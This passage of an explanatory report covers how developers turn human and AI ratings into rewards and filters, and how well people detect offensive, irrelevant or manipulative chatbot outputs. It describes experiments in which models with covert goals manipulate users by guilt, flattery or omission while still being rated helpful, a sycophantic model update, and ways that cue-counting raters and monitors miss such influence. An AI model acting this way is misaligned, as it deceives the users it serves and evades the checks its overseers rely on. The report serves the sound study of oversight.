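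The method also needs plenty of ratings. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, used it to combine scores from five language models. On 1,600 news summaries, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526, and on 50 translations the plain average did slightly better. One reason the method needs so many ratings is that a five-point scale requires a table of 25 error rates for each judge. Ahn's alternative, which needs only five numbers per judge, reached 0.550 on the 50 summaries. Yes-or-no flags require fewer estimates, but data is still scarce when faults are rare. If 0.5% of outputs are manipulative, a rater who reads 1,000 will see about five, too few to measure the rater's sensitivity well.

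### Turning ratings into a reward

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns raters' comparisons into scores, can also be written as

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable, and surprising choices cause larger adjustments. Suppose A leads by one point, which makes it 73% likely to win. When a rater picks B anyway, training pushes the scores towards B with a force proportional to 0.73. When the rater picks A, the push towards A is only 0.27.

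Glaese and colleagues extended the formula to more than two replies by adding a term for each one to the denominator. They also included a reply from an unrelated conversation among the options, which taught the reward model to give off-topic text a low score without asking a rater to flag it. Raters could also mark every option as bad. Training then treated the options as having lost to an imaginary reply with a score of zero, so the least bad reply didn't get credit for winning.

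A developer can combine preferences with flags by subtracting a penalty for predicted violations:

reward = r − λ·v

A reply's overall score is r − λv, where r is its preference score, v is the predicted probability that it breaks a rule, and λ sets how much a violation matters. For example, the parrot reply might have a preference score of 1.5, because raters find it warm, and a violation probability of 0.6. Plain instructions for cancelling might have a preference score of 0.7 and a violation probability of 0.05. When λ is 1, the parrot reply scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.65. When λ is 2, the instructions score higher, at 0.6 to 0.3. The same flags can therefore produce a manipulative chatbot or an honest one, depending on λ, which the raters do not choose.

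Sparrow's reward worked in much the same way. A single classifier took a conversation and one rule as input and predicted whether Sparrow had followed that rule. The researchers averaged these predictions over the rules, put the average and the preference score on a common scale, and added them together. Adding a score for keeping rules has the same effect as subtracting one for breaking them. The reward also included penalties for length and bad formatting. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies more but also made Sparrow break more rules, and adding the rule score reduced the violations.

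More recently, OpenAI has also used several signals to rate replies during training, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. Comparisons are still used too. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, though this data can come from other models as well as people.

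### Blocking, regenerating and retraining

A developer can use a flag, or a classifier trained on flags, to stop an output, replace it or change the model that wrote it. LaMDA's developers did all three. The same model wrote candidate replies and predicted their ratings. The system discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then sent the user the highest-rated remaining reply, weighting sensibleness three times as much as specificity or interestingness. The developers also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million, and trained the model further on those.

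Sparrow also chose among several candidates, usually eight, but had no strict safety threshold. It multiplied a preference factor by the geometric mean of the rule scores, so a reply with a high preference score could be chosen even if it probably broke a rule. For example, a reply that the classifier gives a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the other 22 has a rule factor of 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is about 0.60, which beats the 0.50 of a reply with an average preference score that is certain to break no rules. LaMDA's threshold would have removed a reply with a bad enough safety score however much raters liked it.

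Glaese and colleagues note that choosing among candidate replies requires extra computation every time the system responds, whereas reinforcement learning requires it only during training. Sparrow performed best with both methods. Testers who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a more recent arrangement in which several classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, check conversations for different violations of the company's usage policy. If one detects a probable attempt to write spam, the system can add a warning to Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. In a few cases it stops the reply. When staff find a wider problem, they can rewrite the system prompt or update the reward model for later training. The document is mostly about misuse by users,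 so detecting a chatbot's manipulation of its own users would presumably require another classifier.

| Correction | Speed | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Before the user sees the reply, or partway through it | Easy: adjust or remove the filter | Only the replies that the filter catches |
| Regenerating | A short wait while the model writes again | Easy: turn it off | Only the conversations in which it happens |
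| Rewriting the system prompt | Often within hours | Easy: restore the old prompt | Every conversation that uses the prompt |
| Retraining | Slow: requires ratings, training and fresh tests | Hard: return to an earlier model and lose its other improvements | Every conversation, including kinds that nobody reviewed |

If the language app blocks the parrot reply, the customer doesn't see the guilt trip. But she may see "Sorry, I can't help with that" instead and still not know how to cancel. Blocking the message would then help keep her subscribed, as the manipulation was meant to, so the filter would need to substitute something useful, such as a link to the cancellation page. A filter can also block good replies by mistake. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype filter against attempts to bypass Claude's safety training refused far too much, while an updated version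 increased refusals by 0.38%.

Regenerating the reply gives the customer a better chance of an answer. Even if 60% of the chatbot's drafts for this request contain a guilt trip, the chance that eight separate drafts all do is under 2%. The system can discard the bad drafts and send "Go to Settings, then Subscription, then Cancel." But if its classifier misses a subtler draft, such as "I've loved seeing you grow", a high preference score might put that one first. Regenerating also doesn't change the model, so the next customer who asks will set off the same process.

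If raters flag enough replies like this one, retraining should make the model produce fewer guilt trips about subscriptions, and possibly about other things, such as a user wanting to stop chatting and go to bed. Training too heavily on those flags might also make the model leave out useful information that resembles the flagged replies, such as a true warning that "you'll lose your three unused lessons if you cancel today."

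Some systems can learn from a flag without full retraining. *NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) simulates a tool that recommends repairs in data centres and keeps a score for each situation. When an operator overrides a recommendation, the score for that situation moves part of the way towards zero. If it moves a fifth of the way, 0.8 becomes 0.64. The correction is immediate but affects only that situation, so it is less useful for a chatbot, which seldom has the same conversation twice.

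### Late flags and skewed samples

In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because trial users liked it and other tests looked good. The testers' warning was vague, but it was the best evidence OpenAI had, and nothing in the process required anyone to act on it. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a launch.

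The later corrections were fairly quick. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A company can move this fast only if it still has a good earlier model. If every version had had the fault, OpenAI would have had to use the system prompt to limit it until retraining was finished.

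Customers also keep receiving manipulative messages until retraining is finished. If the language app's chatbot sends 2,000 guilt trips a day and retraining takes six weeks, they will receive 84,000. All the flags from those weeks are about the old model, so a developer who mistakes them for evidence that the new penalty is too weak and raises it again will overcorrect.

Speeding up feedback can also make it worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* partly attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says the company is changing how it collects feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should better reflect whether a reply was good for someone, but it unavoidably takes longer to measure. For example, a customer may not regret keeping her subscription until she notices a year of payments.

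Retraining on an unrepresentative sample of flags can change the system in the wrong direction. Suppose the chatbot guilt-trips 1,000 customers who want to cancel. It persuades 700 to stay, and the other 300 are annoyed and cancel anyway. If 10% of the annoyed customers press the thumbs-down button and only 1% of the persuaded ones do, the company gets 30 complaints about guilt trips that failed and seven about those that worked. Retraining on these complaints would mainly remove the clumsy guilt trips. The remaining ones would be more effective on average, and complaints would fall, so the company might think the retraining had succeeded.

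Training made Sparrow more resistant to attack on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had collected too little data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. They also suspect that many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rules, and so may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rules on medical and legal advice each had over 1,000 ratings, while the rule against sexual aggression had only 284 and wasn't among the failures. For medical questions, the researchers offer another explanation, that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its advice.

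## How reliably do people spot offensive and disconnected outputs?

Developers who don't know which outputs are faulty can still check how reliable raters are by giving several of them the same outputs and measuring how often their answers match. Raters who disagree about an output can't all be applying the same standard correctly, so low inter-rater agreement suggests that the ratings are unreliable. High agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because raters can make the same mistake.

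### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge 1,000 outputs for offensiveness.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater A passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 outputs, or 94%, but most of that agreement concerns outputs that nearly anyone would pass. Each rater flags 5% of the outputs. If they did so at random, they would both flag 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree 90.5% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 9.5% they achieve:

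kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure reflects real disagreement, since when one rater flags an output, the other flags it only 40% of the time.

Larger panels usually need Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. On a scale of harm, for example, it can count "none" versus "extreme" as a bigger disagreement than "none" versus "mild". For the two raters above, alpha is also about 0.37.

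Both measures depend heavily on how common flags are. If the raters had each flagged half the outputs and still disagreed about 60, kappa would have been 0.88. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement, because kappa and alpha can look low when one label dominates, even if the judges usually agree. Other researchers use Gwet's AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance in such cases and gives 0.93 for the same 1,000 outputs. A study that reports an AC1 of 0.93 may therefore have no better raters than one that reports a kappa of 0.37.

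### Disagreement about offence

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how widely opinions vary by having 123 people in the United States, from several ethnic and age groups, rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation. The conversations came from testers who had tried to provoke the chatbot. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made the reply unsafe. The questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, so the test was broader than offence. After the researchers removed 19 unreliable raters, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

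An in-house expert also labelled every conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts considered the reply unsafe and the crowd passed it, and in 4% the reverse happened. The researchers had aimed for a sample split evenly between safe and unsafe conversations. If half were unsafe by the experts' standard, the crowd's majority vote caught 40% of the unsafe replies and flagged 8% of the safe ones. But the experts also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have been better at applying its policy without being better at recognising offence.

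A conversation from a larger companion set, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), illustrates the difficulty. A user assures the chatbot that they are fine, and it replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate and another sulky, and both would have to decide whether it was unsafe "for any reason".

Raters' beliefs can matter more than the demographic categories developers use to balance a panel. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while people who thought hate speech was harmful tended to find them more offensive (0.45). Race made less difference, with average ratings of 3.85 out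 of 5 from Black raters and 3.59 from white raters. Two panels with the same racial balance could therefore still give quite different ratings if their members held different beliefs.

Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary rating work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Again, raters with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Conservative raters were more likely than liberal ones to find posts in African American English offensive or racist. In the first study, traditionalists were more offended by swearing. The same rater can therefore have low sensitivity to one kind of offence and a high false alarm rate for another. People wrote these posts, so the effects may be larger or smaller for chatbot outputs, which tend to be more polite.

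More recent studies of AI outputs find good agreement about severe cases. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an overall alpha of 0.80 for ratings of how harmful outputs were, with 0.82 for GPT-4o but only 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude produced few harmful outputs, most of them would have received the same label, which may have lowered its alpha. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were about whether an output was mildly harmful or not harmful. An output was almost never rated harmless by one person and extremely harmful by another.

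### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind the disagreements in DICES. They used a language model to list each conversation's features, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then found the combinations of features that best predicted each rater's "unsafe" answers, and compared them with the combinations that best predicted the expert labels.

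Some raters mistakenly flagged safe replies because they judged the user's offensive remarks instead of the reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of rejecting an offensive remark. The experts had passed these replies, but the raters' view was reasonable because the guidelines didn't clearly say whether changing the subject was enough. The developer needed to clarify the rule.

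Other disagreements were between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference. They also point out that disagreements caused by unclear rules are hard to separate from those caused by different values, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it will reflect.

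Asking raters the same question twice can help identify mistakes, since a rater who gives two different answers isn't expressing a settled view. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, had two people each label 80 examples twice without knowing it. One changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%). The figures may be different for offensive outputs, but any rating project is likely to have some inconsistency of this kind.

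Lack of knowledge also causes mistakes. One of the two annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) didn't recognise some obscure harmful terms. Other texts were ambiguous. Telling someone to "go back" to a particular region could be a racist insult or travel advice, and the annotators agreed to label such cases as harmless. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people mainly about texts that also divided people, and attributed much of this disagreement to ambiguous texts or instructions. That seems plausible, because boredom and skipped paragraphs can't explain the models' labels.

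If raters disagree because their values differ, a majority vote discards information that the developer may need. Suppose a joke offends everyone in a group that makes up 20% of the audience, and nobody else. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would flag it only about 6% of the time. A bigger panel makes the problem worse because its vote reflects the whole audience more closely. With 101 raters, a majority would almost never flag the joke. Recording that 20% of raters flagged it would let the developer decide whether that was too many.

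Real raters show a similar pattern. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five people judging AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that panels of other raters had marked as safe. Women also flagged more images than men, including most of those that men flagged. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had passed. Keeping every minority flag is only a partial solution because it also keeps the flags of people who misread the question.

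### Irrelevance and unsupported claims

Some early figures for disconnected outputs come from research on Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers judge whether each of 1,477 replies was sensible and specific. LaMDA's developers later adopted the same questions. Workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a reply made sense, with an alpha of 0.42, and 66% of the time about whether it was specific, with an alpha of 0.30. They may have disagreed about sense partly because the question was broad. It told them to answer "does not make sense" if a reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

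The same test included a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, even though they were unhelpful. Meena is now obsolete, and today's chatbots rarely lose track of the conversation so obviously. Their errors are more often hidden in fluent, relevant answers.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that crowd workers are poor at finding such errors. The researchers asked several language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative and persuasive. Workers checked each answer for several types of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

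| Style of answer | Factual errors: workers / researchers | Misrepresenting the request: workers / researchers | Irrelevance: workers / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 14.6% / 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 6.3% / 10.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 3.9% / 5.3% |

These figures give a rough upper limit on the workers' sensitivity, because some flags may have been false alarms. Workers caught at most about 21% of the factual errors in ordinary answers, 9% in assertive answers and 57% in cautious ones. The limits for irrelevance were much higher, at 62% for ordinary answers and 74% for assertive ones.

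The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error. Two further styles varied how complex the language was, making five in all, so each style had about 60 answers if the researchers divided them evenly. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would then be two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which may have influenced their judgements. But neither problem is likely to explain a fivefold gap in the number of factual errors found in ordinary answers.

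Workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to notice that an answer is about the wrong subject, but hardly enough to verify every claim in both answers and also look for repetition, contradictions and bad formatting.

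Hosking and colleagues also found that one obvious fault affects judgements of others. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a completely different request. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But workers were also more likely to say that the misplaced answer was factually wrong or contradicted itself, even though neither fault depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to the detailed questions. If so, people would also rate a tidy, confident answer more favourably on those questions.

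Later research suggests that people do better when they can see relevant evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results beside a language model's answers were better at detecting its false statements. They also thought less of the system, which gives a company a reason not to show the search results.

Without help, many users seem to spot false answers by whether they look bad. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations (false statements by language models). More than half of these people had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Another 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had encountered any, including one who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% who said they had never encountered any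 may have missed them.

### Misread emotion

Raters can't look up the right response to a distressed user, and even experts may apply very different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. When scoring whether the AI had set appropriate boundaries, one expert gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. The first expert gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4.

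The strict expert gave 92% of replies the same score, which provides very little information about which ones are worse. If the expert had instead scored everything two points lower, a developer could have corrected for that by adding two points. The experts' scores for the severity and likelihood of a possible harm were also highly correlated (0.91), so they may have struggled to separate those questions, as Hosking's crowd workers did with types of error. Judging boundaries and noticing that a chatbot has misread someone's mood both require an opinion about what the person needed, though the tasks aren't quite the same.

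### Fatigue, haste, vague instructions and borrowed answers

Agreement between annotators can fall sharply during a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention. Tweet length made little difference to agreement.

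Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and the students labelled them at increasingly different times. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The software hid the students' answers from each other, but those working at the same time could have discussed the tweets.

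In the study that repeated 80 examples from research papers, neither person's labelling drifted much within a batch. But one of them called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on another day. A developer who checks for fatigue only within a shift could miss a change like this.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but they agreed just as often about tweets they had labelled quickly. Their speed increased most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, so they may have been getting used to the task. They also chose to work faster, which is different from having to meet a deadline. In DICES, by contrast, Aroyo and colleagues treated extreme speed as one sign that a rater was unreliable. The median time there was two minutes per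 conversation, and at that pace all 350 would take nearly 12 hours.

Vague instructions cause disagreement even among careful raters. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters complained that some definitions were too narrow and others too open to interpretation. They met regularly to discuss the definitions and ended up agreeing more than crowd workers who did a similar job from a template and couldn't give feedback. Higher agreement doesn't prove that their labels were more accurate, because discussion can lead a whole group to the same mistake. The raters also found toxic material distressing and were willing to spend less time on it.

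Raters may also ask a chatbot to do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task, based on their keystrokes and the style of their summaries. Raters have less to gain from delegating, because clicking "offensive" is much quicker than writing a summary. But delegation is also harder to detect when there is no prose to examine, and chatbots have become far more capable since 2023.

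A model's suggestions can sway raters even when the raters make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, and their labels as a group became more like the model's. Testing a model against these labels raised its score for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model hadn't improved.

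Delegation is particularly hard to detect from agreement statistics. If two raters secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot, their kappa could be close to 1, and a developer might reward them for their consistency. Any error the chatbot made would then look like a judgment two people had reached independently.

### Which fault do people detect better?

People probably detect blatant offence better than they detect disconnected outputs in general, but no study described here settles this. Hosking and colleagues asked workers about harmful content, relevance and facts, but workers marked fewer than 1% of the answers as harmful, too few for a useful comparison. Detection also depends heavily on the type of fault within each category. Insults and answers to the wrong question are easy to notice, but polite stereotypes and invented statistics are not.

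Raters spot offensive outputs most reliably when the guidelines specify whose reaction matters and some of the raters understand the people who might be offended. They will still disagree about borderline cases, but the developer can at least use that disagreement to identify outputs that need another look. Raters spot disconnected outputs most reliably when the fault is visible in the conversation, as with an irrelevant answer or a contradiction between two messages. To judge a factual claim, they need a source and enough time to check it. Without those, five raters may all pass the same confidently stated falsehood, and the developer will see no sign of a problem in their ratings.

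## Can people recognise manipulation by an AI?

An outside rater and the target of manipulation have different chances of noticing it. The rater has been told to look for manipulation, can reread any message in the transcript and has no stake in the advice, but can't see what the target came to believe. The target knows what they wanted from the conversation and may feel pressured, but is focused on their own problem, and the manipulation can also change their opinion of the chatbot. Someone who would spot a trick in another person's transcript could therefore fall for it in their own conversation.

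### Raters reading transcripts

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and a choice of manipulation tactics. In the other two, it had instructions to give balanced advice.

Two trained annotators then scored 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only six (35.3%), but their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 because alpha penalises small differences lightly. The annotators broadly agreed on which conversations were more manipulative, but often disagreed on the exact score. That would be a problem for a developer who blocked everything with a score of 4 or higher.

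The evaluators found it harder to name the tactic. For 98 individual messages, they chose the same label 55% of the time, with an alpha of 0.47. A developer can learn more from labels such as "guilt" or "scarcity" than from a general score, but these results suggest that the labels are less reliable.

The annotators agreed most, with an alpha of 0.80, on how strongly the model had pursued its hidden incentive. This is much easier to judge for someone who knows the incentive. A rater who knows that a chatbot is trying to sell a meditation app can check each message for hints about the app. Most raters of real conversations won't know whether the chatbot has a hidden incentive at all.

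On average, the annotators' manipulation scores separated the manipulative conditions from the neutral ones almost perfectly. This is the best evidence here that people can recognise manipulation in a transcript, but the test was fairly easy. One model had instructions to steer the user and the other to lay out pros and cons without pushing, so a rater could have done well just by noticing which model pushed. Outside the laboratory, a rater also has to distinguish manipulation from a doctor's firm advice or a salesperson's honest enthusiasm. The sample was also small, with 17 conversations spread over six conditions, or about three per condition.

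### Experts, crowd workers and an AI judge

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched far more conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering (turning people against an out-group), false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. For most of the search they used an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate another model's outputs. They checked it against people in three ways.

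The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples that two to five professors with relevant expertise had labelled, and its labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time. For a harder test, they collected up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which gave them many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples, and the judge's accuracy against these labels fell to 57.3%.

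Finally, experts labelled a small number of the borderline cases. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. The negative value means that experts and laypeople agreed slightly less often than expected by chance, so a layperson's flag was practically no guide to an expert's label in these cases.

Akbulut and colleagues think the comparison suggests that the judge had learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues than laypeople had. But 0.15 is also close to chance. The sample was small, and the cases were chosen to be difficult, which made low agreement likely, so these figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary outputs. The safer conclusion is that people and models can recognise blatant cues but agree far less when the cues are subtle.

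The definitions may explain part of the collapse. An appeal to fear, for instance, has to stimulate excessive negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, so a rater can't identify one without knowing how large the danger is. Some participants in India discussed a plan to replace farm subsidies with cash payments. Suppose the model told them, "This will push thousands of small farmers into debt." A rater who went by tone might flag the sentence, while one who knew agricultural economics might consider it a fair forecast.

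### Why counting cues can miss effective manipulation

In the main experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. A second group talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use such cues, and was told not to deceive anyone. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

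In the policy conversations, the judge found cues in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the model's goal, or against the side the cards favoured, switched sides. The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Model told to use cues | Model given only a covert goal | Cards |
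|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, the version instructed to use manipulative cues used them more than three times as often as the version given only a covert goal, but it changed hardly any more minds. The difference in minds changed was not statistically significant for policy or investment. The instructions did lead more people to switch supplements and more people to commit further to an investment they already preferred (49% against 42%). But a developer who judged influence by cue frequency would badly underestimate the version given only a covert goal.

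The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the policy result. Suppose it caught 94% of the responses with cues, roughly its score on the clear examples, and wrongly flagged 5% of those without. Cues would then have appeared in about 28% of the first version's responses and 4% of the second's. This more than sixfold difference would make the similar results even more striking.

Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while othering and doubts about the surrounding world were associated with more belief change. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. But if guilt trips do make people more resistant, raters who flag them are detecting one of the less effective forms of manipulation.

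A list of cues also misses any method that isn't on it. None of the eight cues covers flattery or charm, which can be very effective because people enjoy them. Omission is even harder to count. Suppose a bank's chatbot has a covert goal of selling an expensive fund. It truthfully says that the fund has grown for nine years, that it holds shares in 400 companies and that customers can withdraw their money at any time. It doesn't mention that a nearly identical fund costs a quarter as much. Every sentence would pass a check against the list, but the customer would make a worse decision than if they had known about the cheaper fund.

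However, a change in belief doesn't prove manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to good arguments as well as bad ones. The version with only a covert goal might have persuaded people mostly with relevant facts. Whether that was manipulation depends on the definition. The hidden goal matters to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, while Noggle would ask whether the model led people into a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that cue counts are a poor measure of influence, but not how much of the uncounted influence was manipulative.

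### Automated ratings and changed beliefs

Shen and colleagues tested a similar idea with automated ratings. Each participant had rated a statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o rate all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, and compared GPT-4o's ratings with how much each participant's belief changed.

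Belief change had effectively no correlation with the presence of manipulative strategies (−0.023) or with the results of two other yes-or-no detectors (0.039 and −0.022). Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.137).

The comparison is a flawed test of manipulation detectors because the researchers measured how far beliefs moved in either direction. A participant who became suspicious and moved 30 points away from the model's goal counted the same as one who moved 30 points towards it. A participant who moved that far after a neutral model gave them balanced information also counted the same. A perfect manipulation detector could therefore have scored poorly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting belief change is a different task, and say the detectors may still be useful for detecting manipulation.

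Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. This suggests that transcripts contain evidence about influence that lists of tactics leave out, such as a user who begins to repeat the model's argument. But the models also saw the person's initial rating, which may explain part of the correlation, since someone who starts at 95 can't move up by more than five points.

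### Noticing it from the inside

People being manipulated have less opportunity than raters to look for manipulation, and they seem to miss much of it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help, a second had a hidden objective, and a third had a hidden objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

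In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only a hidden objective and 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with each manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in the financial scenarios, 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but both are well below 60%.

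Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden objective found it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose agent also used tactics, compared with 97.5% for the helpful agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.4% for the agent with only a hidden objective and 87.1% for the helpful agent, so it would have been hard to tell the two agents apart from users' ratings.

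The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one anyway.

| Agent | Share who mentioned a motive: financial | Share who mentioned a motive: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These figures are lower limits, because a person can be suspicious without writing it down. A direct question would probably have drawn out more suspicion, though it might also have suggested the idea. In the financial study, adding tactics more than doubled the share of people who mentioned a motive but didn't increase the share of harmful choices. The groups were small, and the percentages imply about five suspicious people out of 38 in one and 11 out of 38 in the other. But Akbulut and colleagues found the same pattern for policy, where the more conspicuous method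 was no more effective.

The third agent mostly chose pleasant tactics. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its responses and used guilt in only 5.1%. A user who thinks of manipulation as bullying might well mistake such an agent for a good listener.

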